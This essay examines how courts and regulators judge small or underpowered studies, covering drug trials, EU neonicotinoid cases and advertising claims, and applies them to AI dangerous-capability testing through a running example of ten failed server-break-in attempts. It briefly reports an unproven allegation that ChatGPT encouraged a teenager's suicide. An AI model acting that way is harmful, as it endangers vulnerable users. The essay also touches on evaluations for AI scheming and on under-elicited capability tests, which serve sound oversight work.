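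If a tester presumes a model safe and flags it only after four successes in ten attempts, the test has 83% power against a model with a true success rate of 50%. If the model succeeds three times, the tester doesn't flag it, and the developer can truthfully report a negative finding from a test with 83% power. But a dangerous model with a 50% rate produces three successes about 12% of the time, and a safe model with a 10% rate does so about 6% of the time, so the result is about twice as likely from the dangerous model as from the safe one. A reader who saw only the power and the verdict would be badly misled, because they wouldn't see the alarming count of three successes in ten.

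### An inconclusive study is not evidence of harm

Schachtman also objects that showing a study was too small does not show that the drug has any effect. Kaye and Stern make a related point about courts that admit results with very large p-values on the ground that significance is only a convention. They agree that it is only a convention, but argue that a result easily explained by chance is still not reliable evidence of an effect.

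An authority cannot meet the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", merely by showing that a test had a less than 50% chance of detecting a dangerous capability. A test of five attempts has about 41% power against a success rate of 10%, so it would miss a model with that rate about 59% of the time. But that figure assumes the model is dangerous, which is the point in dispute. If only one such model in ten has the 10% rate and the others have a rate of 1%, the chance that this one is dangerous after five failures is about 6%. Kaye and Stern reject a similar argument, that courts should match the risks of false alarms and misses to the burden of proof, because neither risk is the probability of a hypothesis.

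Schachtman adds that a small study may be useful, and that many small studies can be very useful. His example is *Cooley v. Lincoln Electric*, a 2010 case about welding fumes and Parkinson's disease. The judge worried that a defence expert had treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was no harm. Schachtman thinks that worry is sound for one study but misplaced for this body of research, in which nearly every study had found a relative risk near or below 1. A later analysis that pooled the studies found a lower risk among the exposed workers.

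A developer can fairly ask for its tests to be combined in the same way. If three teams each tried the practice server ten times under equally good conditions and failed every time, nobody should dismiss the three tests one by one. Together they are 30 failures, enough to exclude a success rate of 10%. The developer can't combine tests of different capabilities this way, or include tests of an older, weaker model.

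This objection is a full defense only against the charge that a developer's model is dangerous. A charge of misleading statements or poor testing needn't depend on whether the capability exists. This is consistent with Schachtman's own reasoning. He gives misses little weight in product cases because the parties don't usually have to prove that a product is harmless. A developer that relies on a negative finding to release a model without safeguards has taken on a task much closer to proving that the model is harmless.

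### Small samples in employment discrimination

In discrimination cases, the employee usually brings the statistics, and the employer may reply that the sample is too small. Kaye and Stern quote the contention in *United States v. New York City Board of Education* (2007) that samples were "too small to allow for meaningful statistical analysis". They note that judges often respond by comparing the sample with those in earlier cases, and cite *Timmerman v. U.S. Bank*, from the same year, as another example.

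They think sample size alone is a poor measure of reliability, because even a small sample can yield a significant result. Suppose an employer promotes all five men who apply and none of the five women. Fisher's exact test, which works for samples of any size, gives a p-value of 0.8%, so ten people are enough to show a significant difference when it is this large.

The same ten people would be poor evidence that an employer does not discriminate. If the true promotion rates were 80% for men and 40% for women, the test would reach significance only about 14% of the time. A small sample, whether of ten people or ten attempts by a model, weakens a finding of "no difference" much more than a finding of a large difference.

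Sample sizes from past cases would be a poor guide to how many attempts a capability test needs. A tribunal might accept 50 attempts when the threshold is 10%, but that wouldn't make 50 the right number for the next model if its threshold is 1%.

The Supreme Court gave lawyers a rule of thumb in two discrimination cases from 1977. With large samples, a result more than "two or three standard deviations" from what chance would produce looks suspicious. Ten attempts are too few for even a complete run of failures to meet this standard. A model at the 10% threshold should succeed about once in ten attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so ten failures are only about one standard deviation below expectation. Reaching two standard deviations below expectation takes 36 straight failures.

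Courts have also dealt with samples so large that even unimportant differences are statistically significant. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the disparity affecting older workers had a p-value of one in 50,000 but amounted to only about 50 hires out of nearly 7,300, and the appeals court held that this was not enough for a trial. Another appeals court has held that employees needn't show that a disparity is practically important to start a case. Either side in a dispute over capability tests could use this disagreement. A developer with a million automated attempts could find that its new model is better than the old one by a statistically significant margin that makes no difference to safety, and an authority would still have to ask how large the gain was.

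### Firearms examiners and upper limits

Forensic examiners face a problem closer to the developer's, because they want to show that something almost never happens. An examiner who compares cartridge cases, for example, wants to tell the jury that false matches are rare. But the 45 correct answers in Kaye and Stern's example are compatible with a false match in about one comparison in 15.

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised President Obama, reviewed methods for matching forensic samples to their source in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It wanted examiners to prove their accuracy on samples whose source the researchers knew, and to report the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of false matches as well as the observed rate. For firearms, it found only one study with a suitable design, in which examiners made 22 false matches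 in 1,443 conclusive comparisons. The observed rate was one in 66, and the upper limit was one in 46. PCAST concluded that one study was not enough to establish the method's validity, but left the courts to decide whether to admit the evidence.

Many judges continued to admit firearms examiners' testimony, often with limits on how certain the examiner could sound. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The studies could support testimony that the marks were consistent with that gun, but not the stronger claim. The judges were less concerned with the number of comparisons than with how the studies counted "inconclusive" answers and how often examiners disagreed with themselves and each other when re-examining the same items.

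That makes the forensic cases weak support for a rule about sample size, but they are better support for a remedy. The Maryland court limited the witness to conclusions the studies supported, without having to call the method worthless or find that this particular match was wrong. The equivalent remedy would have the developer with the practice server report its ten failures with the upper limit on the model's success rate, and withdraw the statement that the model is below its 10% threshold.

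## Cases in which the adequacy of the test was itself the issue

European law allows a pesticide on the market only if the evidence shows that bee colonies will not suffer unacceptable effects. A regulator can therefore restrict a pesticide without proving that it has killed anything, whereas a beekeeper who sues the manufacturer over a dead colony has to prove that the pesticide killed it. Under rules like this, a company can lose permission to sell a product or advertise a benefit because its study was poor. Cases decided under such rules are therefore a better guide than product lawsuits to what might happen to an AI developer with a legal duty to test. In most of these cases, sample size was one defect among several, and it decided the outcome on its own mainly where a regulator had set a required sample size in advance.

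### A trial with sixty hives and ten fields

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses pesticide risks for the European Commission. In guidance from 2013, it proposed that a pesticide should not reduce the strength of a honeybee colony (roughly, its size) by more than 7%. A field trial meant to check this has to be able to detect a 7% loss, so a power calculation for the trial uses a 7% loss as the alternative hypothesis.

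That year, Pilling and colleagues published a four-year trial of thiamethoxam, an insecticide made by Syngenta, on maize in three regions of France and oilseed rape in two. Each region had one field grown from treated seed and one from untreated seed, with six hives at each. The trial had sixty hives in all, but worse weather or poorer flowers near one field would affect all six of its hives. The comparison between treated and untreated fields therefore rested on three pairs of fields for maize and two for rape. Treating the hives as independent would be the same mistake as treating a thousand attempts at five practice servers as a thousand independent results.

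Pilling and colleagues declined to do a formal statistical analysis of their thiamethoxam field trial because such an analysis would have had too little power to detect anything but very large effects, and could have misled readers. Instead they plotted averages over time, saw no clear separation between treated and untreated hives, and concluded that thiamethoxam posed a low risk to honeybees. They argued that expert interpretation was vital because a trial with enough fields for robust statistics was impractical.

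In *An experiment on the impact of a neonicotinoid pesticide on honeybees*, Schick, Greenwood and Buckland (2017) analysed data that Syngenta gave them. They averaged the hives at each site and, for most measures, combined the years too, which left six data points for maize and four for rape. The rape model used those four points to estimate three quantities (a baseline, a difference between regions and the effect of treatment), which left one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate for rape and 4.3 for maize, instead of the usual 1.96.

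The intervals were therefore very wide. Schick and colleagues made 24 estimates of the effect of treatment on the contents of the hives at the oilseed rape fields over the first four years, such as the area of comb filled with eggs or pollen. None was statistically significant, and most slightly favored the treated hives. But 23 of the 24 intervals included a loss of more than 20%, and 15 included a loss of more than half. Across both crops and all five years, only two of 60 intervals for hive contents excluded a loss of 10%.

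Four of the 64 results in the reanalysis were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. Two favored the treated hives and two the untreated ones. The reanalysis is therefore not evidence that thiamethoxam harmed the bees, but it does show that the trial could not distinguish a harmless pesticide from a very damaging one.

Schick and colleagues object most strongly to the idea that experts can be reassured by looking at a graph of data too sparse for statistical analysis. The graph adds no information beyond what a formal analysis would use, so the experts' conclusions depend on what they believed beforehand. That seems right, and a developer would make the same mistake if it dismissed confidence intervals for its ten attempts as meaningless but still called the results reassuring.

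They go further and argue that if a trial can't practically be large enough, there is no point in running it. This is too strict if several small trials can be combined. The argument is more persuasive for a single trial whose owner will cite it as evidence of safety, as they say people did with this one in public debate.

The trial also had a systematic error that more fields would not have fixed. It mostly counted bees that died at the hive, although many may have died elsewhere. The sheets laid out to catch dead bees covered 15 square metres in fields that averaged two hectares, and they caught 79 bees over the whole experiment. If the insecticide made bees lose their way home, deaths at the hive could have fallen while total deaths rose.

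### Why 7%?

EFSA's figure was in dispute. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council pointed out that the figure's exact origin was unclear. Thorbek and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the field trial, used a computer model of a colony to argue that a 20% loss was safe. Others wanted studies able to detect effects of 6% to 11%. Schick and colleagues concluded that 10% was probably enough to cause concern and 20% certainly was.

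The choice of threshold greatly affects how many fields the trial needs. Suppose, for illustration, that paired fields differ for reasons unrelated to the pesticide, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A trial then needs about seven pairs of fields for 80% power to detect a 20% loss, but about 38 pairs to detect a 7% loss. Two or three pairs are too few for either threshold, so this trial's critics didn't need to win the argument about which one to use. A company with ten pairs would have needed to win that argument, because ten pairs are enough for the 20% threshold but not for the 7% one.

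Schick and colleagues also note that the trial followed the official European guidelines of its time. Following them might protect a company from being accused of carelessness, but it didn't make the results any more informative. EFSA has since changed its goal, and its 2023 guidance allows a 10% reduction for honeybees.

### What the European judges required

In May 2013, the Commission banned many uses of thiamethoxam and two related insecticides, clothianidin and imidacloprid. Bayer and Syngenta sued and lost in the EU General Court in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), case T-429/13. Bayer appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost again in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), case C-499/18 P. Syngenta did not appeal, so the second judgment does not cover thiamethoxam. Statistical power did not decide either case. The Commission relied on a risk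 assessment that EFSA finished at the end of 2012, before the article by Pilling and colleagues or its reanalysis came out.

The EU General Court explained that a company seeking approval for a pesticide substance has to prove that the substance meets the criteria (paragraphs 137 to 139). If the Commission reviews the approval before it expires, the Commission has to show that the substance no longer meets them (paragraph 140).

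The Commission can meet that second burden without resolving the scientific uncertainty, but it needs solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt about whether the substance meets the criteria. Under paragraph 142, it can meet the burden by showing that the law has become stricter and that the studies behind the original approval were "insufficient to identify all the risks for bees". This comes close to treating an inadequate test as a sufficient reason to act.

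Bayer complained that under this reasoning a change in the law would be enough to end an approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in paragraph 104 that the Commission also needs new data that undermine the earlier conclusion. Once the Commission has produced solid evidence of doubt, the burden returns to the company to show that its substance meets the criteria (paragraph 130). An authority that had only calculated the low power of the old studies would probably fail at the first step, because a gap in the evidence doesn't show that there is a risk.

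The Commission had evidence of risk as well as missing data. EFSA had identified high acute risks to bees from dust during sowing, from nectar and pollen, and from droplets that maize seedlings exude, and had listed many questions it couldn't answer for lack of data. The judges applied the precautionary principle, a general rule of EU law that allows authorities to act against a possible danger before it is fully demonstrated. Under paragraph 119 of the 2018 judgment, authorities may impose restrictions when studies are too few, inconclusive or imprecise to settle whether a risk exists, provided that real harm remains likely if the risk materialises. But paragraph 116 rules out measures based on "mere conjecture".

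### Why the companies' studies did not save them

The companies relied heavily on monitoring data, which come from observing bees near crops that farmers have treated as usual. Syngenta referred to several thousand pages of these data. Bayer argued that if bee deaths didn't rise where farmers used the insecticides, the insecticides weren't causing deaths.

The judges rejected this in paragraphs 208 to 212. Monitoring programmes typically have no untreated control group, and nobody controls the weather, the neighbouring crops or how much insecticide the bees encounter. Monitoring can therefore reveal signs of a risk but can't show that there is none. Field studies, which have control groups and defined conditions, can in principle show that a risk is absent. Because the objection was to the design of the monitoring, more evidence of the same kind would not have met it. An AI developer that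 points to months of public use without a known disaster offers much the same kind of evidence.

EFSA set aside some of the companies' other studies because they concerned uses outside its assessment or had design flaws that made them less useful or conclusive (paragraph 362). It disregarded one study from 1999 because the study left out essential information about the test conditions (paragraph 369). Too small a sample could count as a design flaw under this approach, but the judges did not single it out.

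EFSA found a risk even though it had only four field studies on the droplets from maize seedlings. Three of them indicated an acute danger when the plants emerged. EFSA acknowledged that so few studies left uncertainty, but the judges accepted its finding (paragraphs 412 to 414).

Weak evidence could also count against the Commission. It had banned spraying the insecticides on leaves, a use EFSA had not assessed, partly because the chemicals might travel down through the plant. The judges found the studies on both sides too weak for the Commission to assume this (appeal judgment, paragraph 150). The ban was upheld because spray also lands on the soil, where roots can take it up.

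The court was just as wary of a survey Bayer cited as evidence that amateur gardeners follow the instructions on pesticide labels. Bayer had supplied only excerpts, which didn't show who ran the survey, how they chose the participants or whether those people were representative. The court therefore found that the survey had very limited value as evidence (paragraph 555 of the 2018 judgment). Its criticism concerned the selection of the sample rather than its size.

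A power calculation would have been difficult in any case, because nobody had agreed on how large an effect the test should detect. The law required that a pesticide have no "unacceptable" effects on colony survival and development, but it didn't specify a percentage. Member states had still not approved EFSA's 2013 guidance when the judges heard the case in February 2017. The former head of EFSA's pesticides unit told British legislators that, without criteria, his team often couldn't finish its risk assessment (paragraph 249).

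The lack of an alternative weakened the patients' criticism of the trials in the American lawsuit over Avandia, but it hurt the companies in the bee cases, because unanswered questions counted against them once the Commission had raised a solid doubt.

Bayer and Syngenta complained that they never had a fair chance to fill the gaps, since the new test methods did not yet exist. The EU General Court accepted that better tests might have cleared some uses and that EFSA's conclusions might contain "false alarms" (paragraphs 308 and 393). But it held that the Commission was entitled to decide that waiting two and a half to four years was too long (paragraphs 318 and 325). On appeal, the judges added that the right to be heard does not include time to do new studies (paragraph 94).

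These judgments strongly support restricting a product whose tests leave a serious doubt, but they give weaker support for punishing the company that ran the tests. The Commission was trying to prevent future harm, and judges intervene in such decisions only for manifest errors. The pesticide regulation is also expressly based on the precautionary principle and requires approval before sale. By contrast, developers of general-purpose AI models don't need approval under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine them only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

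### Health claims in advertisements

American advertising law requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim, so companies can be punished for claiming more than their studies support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, has to show that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence, but it doesn't have to show that the product fails to work. A later study that supports the claim doesn't satisfy the rule.

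*POM Wonderful v. FTC*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2015, concerned advertisements suggesting that pomegranate juice could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. POM had spent tens of millions of dollars on research. One finding it favored was a reduction of up to 30% in arterial plaque, from a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine did not. A later trial with 289 participants found no significant benefit overall, but POM kept promoting the smaller study's result.

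The court upheld the FTC's finding that POM's advertisements were deceptive. It agreed that claims about treating or preventing disease needed randomized, controlled trials on people. Sample size was one of several problems with POM's evidence. Some studies had no control group or placebo, and a study of erectile dysfunction fell short of statistical significance.

The FTC had also ordered POM to have at least two such trials before making any future claim about disease. The court cut this to one, because the First Amendment protects truthful advertising and the FTC had not justified demanding two trials in every case. If a company had one large and convincing trial, requiring a second could keep useful information from consumers. A regulator that requires a particular amount of testing may therefore have to explain why less would not be enough, at least where the requirement restricts what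 a company may say.

POM could still describe limited evidence accurately. A company may report that a study is small and promising. The developer with the practice server could likewise report its ten failures as limited evidence.

The comparison is limited because POM was claiming a benefit. It needed a statistically significant result, which a small trial made harder to get, so the rule gave it a reason to run larger trials. A comparable rule for a developer that reports no sign of danger would have to require an upper confidence limit below the threshold.

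The government did much worse later in 2015 against Bayer, over advertisements for a probiotic called Phillips' Colon Health. Bayer had agreed in an earlier settlement to make such claims only with "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The government asked a federal court in New Jersey to hold the company in contempt, arguing that this standard required randomized trials of the specific product. Bayer had no such trials, but it had about a hundred published studies of the ingredients and related bacteria.

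The judge ruled for Bayer. To prove contempt, the government needed clear and convincing evidence that Bayer had violated the order, and the order didn't mention randomized trials, so Bayer couldn't have known from the wording that it needed them. The result depended on fair notice and the high standard of proof for contempt, not on the size of any study. But an authority that relies on a phrase like "high scientific rigour" to demand a particular number of attempts should expect the same defense.

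### Drug trials and fixed margins

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that their drugs work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse or withdraw approval if that evidence is missing, without proving that the drug is useless or harmful.

The Supreme Court upheld this system in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). It agreed that doctors' impressions of a drug, however sincere, could not replace controlled studies. It also let the FDA withdraw approval without a hearing if a company's studies plainly failed to meet the agency's regulations. But the justices distinguished precise requirements from those that call for judgment, such as the requirement that a study use a suitable method of selecting patients. A company whose studies raise that kind of question can be entitled to a hearing, as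 Hynson was.

A study's report usually makes it obvious if there was no control group, but whether the study had enough patients is normally a matter of judgment unless a rule supplies the number. FDA regulations don't set a general minimum. For trials meant to show that a new drug is similar to an existing one, however, they call for the report to assess the study's ability to have detected a difference. The FDA therefore asks about something very close to power when a small study would otherwise favor the company.

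The FDA has sometimes gone further and set a maximum risk that a trial must exclude. In 2008, after the controversy over Avandia, it issued guidance on heart attacks, strokes and similar events in trials of new diabetes drugs. Companies had to calculate a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the event rate in patients taking the drug to the rate in a control group. The upper end of the interval determined what they had to do next.

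| Top of the interval | Consequence under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs another large safety trial before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company generally needs a further trial afterwards to show that the figure is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further trial of these risks |

This puts the cost of a small trial on the company. Suppose a trial records 30 heart attacks and strokes, 15 in each of two equal groups. The estimated ratio is exactly 1, but the interval reaches about 2.0, so the drug misses even the looser limit. If the drug is truly neutral, the number of events a company needs for a 90% chance of getting below a limit M is about

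4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 611. The FDA didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous or argue about which increase in risk mattered, because it had chosen the limits beforehand.

The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2020, after the trials that followed it had not found that the new diabetes drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes in the way the agency had feared. The agency proposed replacing the two limits, which had governed how precise the risk estimate had to be, with minimum amounts of patient exposure to the drug, including at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials.

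A similar limit applies to drugs that might disturb the heart's rhythm. ICH E14, a guideline that regulators in several regions adopted from 2005, covers studies of whether a drug prolongs the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat. Under the guideline, a study is negative only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. If the estimated effect is 3 milliseconds with a standard error of 5, the upper limit is about 11 and the study is not negative. With four times as many participants, the standard error would halve and the upper limit would be about 7, so the same estimate would pass.

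The usual study under ICH E14 also includes a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. If the study fails to detect that drug's effect, its negative result for the new drug is weak evidence. Including the known drug checks the method as well as the sample size, much as running the same attacks on an AI model known to be dangerous would. A study that fails to meet the 10-millisecond limit doesn't automatically keep a drug off the market, but it normally leads to closer monitoring of patients' hearts in later trials.

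Under both limits, whether a test is adequate depends almost entirely on sample size. Setting them required experts to agree on a measurement and a tolerable risk, and there are few such agreements for dangerous capability tests. A regulator could more easily adopt the same type of rule by requiring each developer to state its own limit before testing and then show that the results rule out a value that high.

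### No separate claim for failing to test

Injured people have sued manufacturers for inadequate testing, but many American courts refuse to treat it as a separate claim. These courts ask whether the product had a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or an inadequate warning, and consider poor testing only as part of the explanation for the defect.

In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that poor testing injures nobody unless it leads the company to sell a product that is defective in one of these ways. A California appeals court reached a similar result in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), in which a woman blamed breast implants for her illness. She wanted the jury to consider whether the manufacturer had breached a separate duty to conduct long-term tests. The court refused, because the link between that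 breach and her injury would have depended on the unknown results of tests nobody had run.

This is a serious obstacle for anyone seeking compensation because an AI developer tested too little. A claimant can calculate that ten attempts had a 35% chance of missing a capability at the 10% threshold. But the size of the test matters little unless the claimant can also show what twenty more attempts would have found, and that the developer would have acted on the result in time to prevent the injury.

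The obstacle is much smaller for a public authority. Courts reject the separate claim because compensation requires an injury and a cause, but a legislature can impose a duty to test and penalize the breach without requiring either. The decisions suggest that judges won't create such a duty where the legislature has left it out, so an authority needs to find it in a statute or in a promise that the statute makes enforceable.

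### Investors who were not told about a weakness

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about its research, but a poorly designed study is not enough to win. They have to show that a statement was false or misleading in a way that mattered to a reasonable investor, and that the company acted with intent or something close to it.

*Tongue v. Sanofi*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2016, involved investors who would receive extra payments if the FDA approved Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, by a certain date. In Sanofi's single-blind trials, the specialists who rated the patients didn't know who had received the drug, but the patients and their doctors did. The FDA repeatedly told the company in private that it was worried about this design, while Sanofi's executives spoke optimistically about approval. The agency rejected the drug in December 2013, and the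 rights to the extra payments lost most of their value. The FDA approved Lemtrada less than a year later without requiring new trials.

The court dismissed the investors' claims. Sanofi had offered opinions about its prospects, and a company can state an honest opinion without disclosing every fact that points the other way. The FDA had also said that a very large treatment effect might overcome its concerns, so Sanofi's optimism didn't conflict with what it knew. The investors were sophisticated and could see from public information that the trials were single-blind and that the FDA generally preferred double-blind ones. The dispute was about the blinding, and the number of patients played no part in the decision.

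A developer that publishes its ten attempts and then says it believes the model is safe could rely on *Tongue*. The case is much less useful to a developer that doesn't disclose the number, because its readers can't discover the weakness. It is also a weaker precedent for statements to the public or a state official under a law such as SB 53, because the court assumed an audience of experienced investors who knew how drug approval works.

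The Supreme Court considered statistical significance directly in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam and had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company told investors that business was going well and dismissed the suggestion of a link. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports couldn't matter to a reasonable investor because they were too few to show a statistically significant risk.

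The justices unanimously rejected that argument. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so investors may reasonably care about it too. The source, content and context of the reports all mattered. The investors didn't have to prove at that stage that Zicam caused the loss of smell, and the Court did not decide whether it did.

*Matrixx* is most useful against a developer that has seen an alarming result and left it out of its disclosures. If a model breaks into the practice server once in ten attempts, the developer can't safely omit that success on the ground that one result proves nothing statistically. The case helps much less when all ten attempts fail, because the company in *Matrixx* kept warning signs from investors, and this developer has none to disclose, only a test too small to produce them reliably.

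## What an authority would have to show, and how a developer could answer

An authority that wants to act on the ten failed attempts at the practice server can't point to a capability the tests missed, so it must build its case mostly from the developer's own documents. A developer that releases a model without special safeguards, on the grounds that the model can't do something dangerous, is making what researchers call an inability argument. This is one kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability arguments, and says that most of the work lies in justifying the thresholds and showing that the tests are valid.

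Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) write out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They then pick the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone without technical training find flaws in critical infrastructure, and choose tasks to represent each one. They set scores that separate a novice from a more skilled attacker, run the tests, and argue that the testers drew out everything the model could do. At each step they list the evidence needed and the ways the claim could fail. An authority can check whether each step holds.

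| What the authority has to establish | In the running example | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim | The model is below the 10% threshold | System card, reports to regulators |
| The decision rule | Any success counts as a crossing | Test plan, scoring instructions |
| The alternative | A true success rate of 10% | Framework, risk scenarios |
| The power of the design | About 65% | Planned attempts, logs of every run |
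| The weight of the result | Main reason for release without safeguards | Release memo, minutes |
| A feasible better design | 29 attempts | Run times, computing budget, schedule |
| The duty | Rigorous testing in Europe, honest statements in California | Framework, code commitments |
| Fault | Nobody calculated what ten attempts could show | Messages, drafts, staff objections |

### Getting from a claim to a number

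If the developer never wrote down a decision rule, the authority has to infer one from the report. The developer might object that it would have disregarded a single success, but this weakens its position, because a rule requiring two successes in ten detects a model at the threshold only 26% of the time.

The developer's threshold supplies the alternative of 10%, but its risk scenarios may support a lower one. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to develop such scenarios. Suppose one describes an attacker who can make fifty attempts, and the framework calls an even chance of a break-in unacceptable. The attacker has an even chance when

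1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.5

which gives a success rate, p, of about 1.4% per attempt. Ten attempts have only about a 13% chance of detecting a model with that rate. The authority needs both parts of this argument from the developer's documents. If the scenario mentions fifty attempts but the framework doesn't say what chance of a break-in is tolerable, the even chance is the authority's own choice, and the developer can contest it.

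The developer also needs to record how it chose the tasks. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. A list of the practice servers the developer considered and rejected would help the authority check for this.

### Counting what the developer ran

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a step in which testers run each task and use the results to estimate the probability that the model can solve it. The authority needs the raw logs for this step because a published count may not be the relevant one.

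Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one such response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

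The authority may also find from the logs that some attempts tested nothing. If three of the ten runs at the practice server crashed before the model could start, seven remain, and the power to detect a 10% success rate falls from 65% to 52%. The authority should calculate the power of the plan and the effect of the crashes separately, because a developer is responsible for planning too few attempts, while a crash may be bad luck unless the developer noticed it and decided not to repeat the run.

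### Reliance, and a better test

A weak test matters little if nobody relied on it. Under the European Code, a signatory's report on its model must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The authority can remove the ten attempts from that justification and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the release. A set of multiple-choice questions about computer security probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

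The authority then has to show that the developer could have done better before the release, with the tools and time it had. Suppose each attempt takes two hours and the developer can run ten at once. Nineteen more attempts would have added about four hours. The authority only has to show that 29 failures would have supported the developer's claim about the threshold and that ten did not, whether or not the extra attempts would have uncovered a dangerous capability.

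### The duty and the fault

In Europe, the authority would argue that a signatory broke its commitment to rigorous testing and therefore its duty under the AI Act to evaluate the model properly. In California, the simplest case concerns the developer's statement that its model was below a 10% success rate, when its data were compatible with 26%. A case that the developer broke its own framework depends more on the wording, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

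The European Commission also has to prove intent or negligence before it can fine a company, and in California a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should hold professional AI developers to the standard of a prudent expert in their field, though a European court might reason differently. Such an expert would know how little ten failures prove, since the calculation takes one line and doctors have used a shortcut for it since 1983.

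Internal documents would usually be stronger evidence of fault than a power calculation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a lawsuit by the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly after encouragement from ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. The allegations are unproven, and the case isn't about dangerous capability tests. But a developer would struggle to justify a message showing that it cut its planned 29 attempts to ten to meet a launch date.

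### Changing the facts

If the developer had reported its ten failures with the upper limit of 26%, and had not claimed to be below the threshold, the case that its statements were misleading would mostly disappear. But the case that its testing was inadequate could become stronger, because the developer would have acknowledged that its data didn't exclude its own threshold and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of tort liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. An authority that used published intervals mainly as admissions could have the same effect, so it would do better to start with developers that published no interval.

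Suppose the developer had published only the sentence "the model has no capability to break into protected servers". That sentence names no threshold, so the authority can't take an alternative from it. The authority hardly needs one to dispute the claim, because ten failures don't exclude any success rate below 26% and so can't show that the capability is absent. But to show that the test itself was inadequate, the authority has to find a threshold in the framework or the internal records.

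If the model had failed all 100 attempts but the developer had given it poor tools, the power argument would not work. A model with a 10% success rate would almost never fail 100 times in a row, and the upper limit on the success rate with those tools would be about 3%. The authority would have to argue under-elicitation instead. To maintain that the model could succeed 10% of the time with proper tools, the authority would have to show that the poor tools had cut the success rate to less than about a third of that.

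The best evidence would be a new test of the same version of the model, using tools that were available at the time. Transcripts could also help. If 80 of the 100 attempts stalled because the model tried to use a standard scanning program that the developer hadn't installed, only the other 20 tested the model's ability much. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, so the sample is too small after all.

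How good the testers' tools had to be depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues would accept limited effort for an unsophisticated attacker. For the most demanding cases, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain, and to submit their report and transcripts to independent review. A developer that did this has a good answer to the charge of inadequate assessment, even if someone later finds a better method.

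### When other evidence supports the finding

A developer will often reply that it never relied on the ten attempts alone. This reply can be a complete answer if earlier models' results or security experts gave the developer good reason to think the capability was unlikely.

The developer's own forecasts are a useful check on those grounds. The European Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have already reached. A developer that predicted in its framework that it would have such a model this year can't easily argue that it had every reason to expect a negative result, whereas a prediction of three years would support that argument, because it was written before the test.

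The other evidence also has to be independent of the test's weaknesses. Several tests that lack the same tools may all be wrong for the same reason, and expert opinion adds little if the experts mainly looked at the ten failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) says that tests for dangerous capabilities are a cautious basis for a safety argument only when the developer shows a large margin of safety, because better software around a released model can make it more dangerous. Transcripts that show how far the model got can help establish that margin.

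### When the threshold is in words

Many developers would say that the running example is unrealistic because their thresholds aren't percentages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, and that designing suitable tests for them takes an enormous amount of work on how harm might occur. Testers can't watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may have to ask the amateur multiple-choice questions about the process.

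Goemans and colleagues defend a qualitative limit on overall risk as the most honest choice, because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. That is a good reason not to accuse a developer of evasion merely because its framework states its limit in words. But they do set performance thresholds for individual sets of tasks, based on how well people of different skill levels do on them. A developer can likewise keep its overall threshold in words and specify which test scores would worry it.

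This is close to a requirement for signatories of the European Code. They may express risk estimates qualitatively, but the capability levels they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must be measurable. A signatory with no measurable level for cyberattacks has a separate compliance problem, because the Code lists cyberattacks among the risks that every signatory must assess this way.

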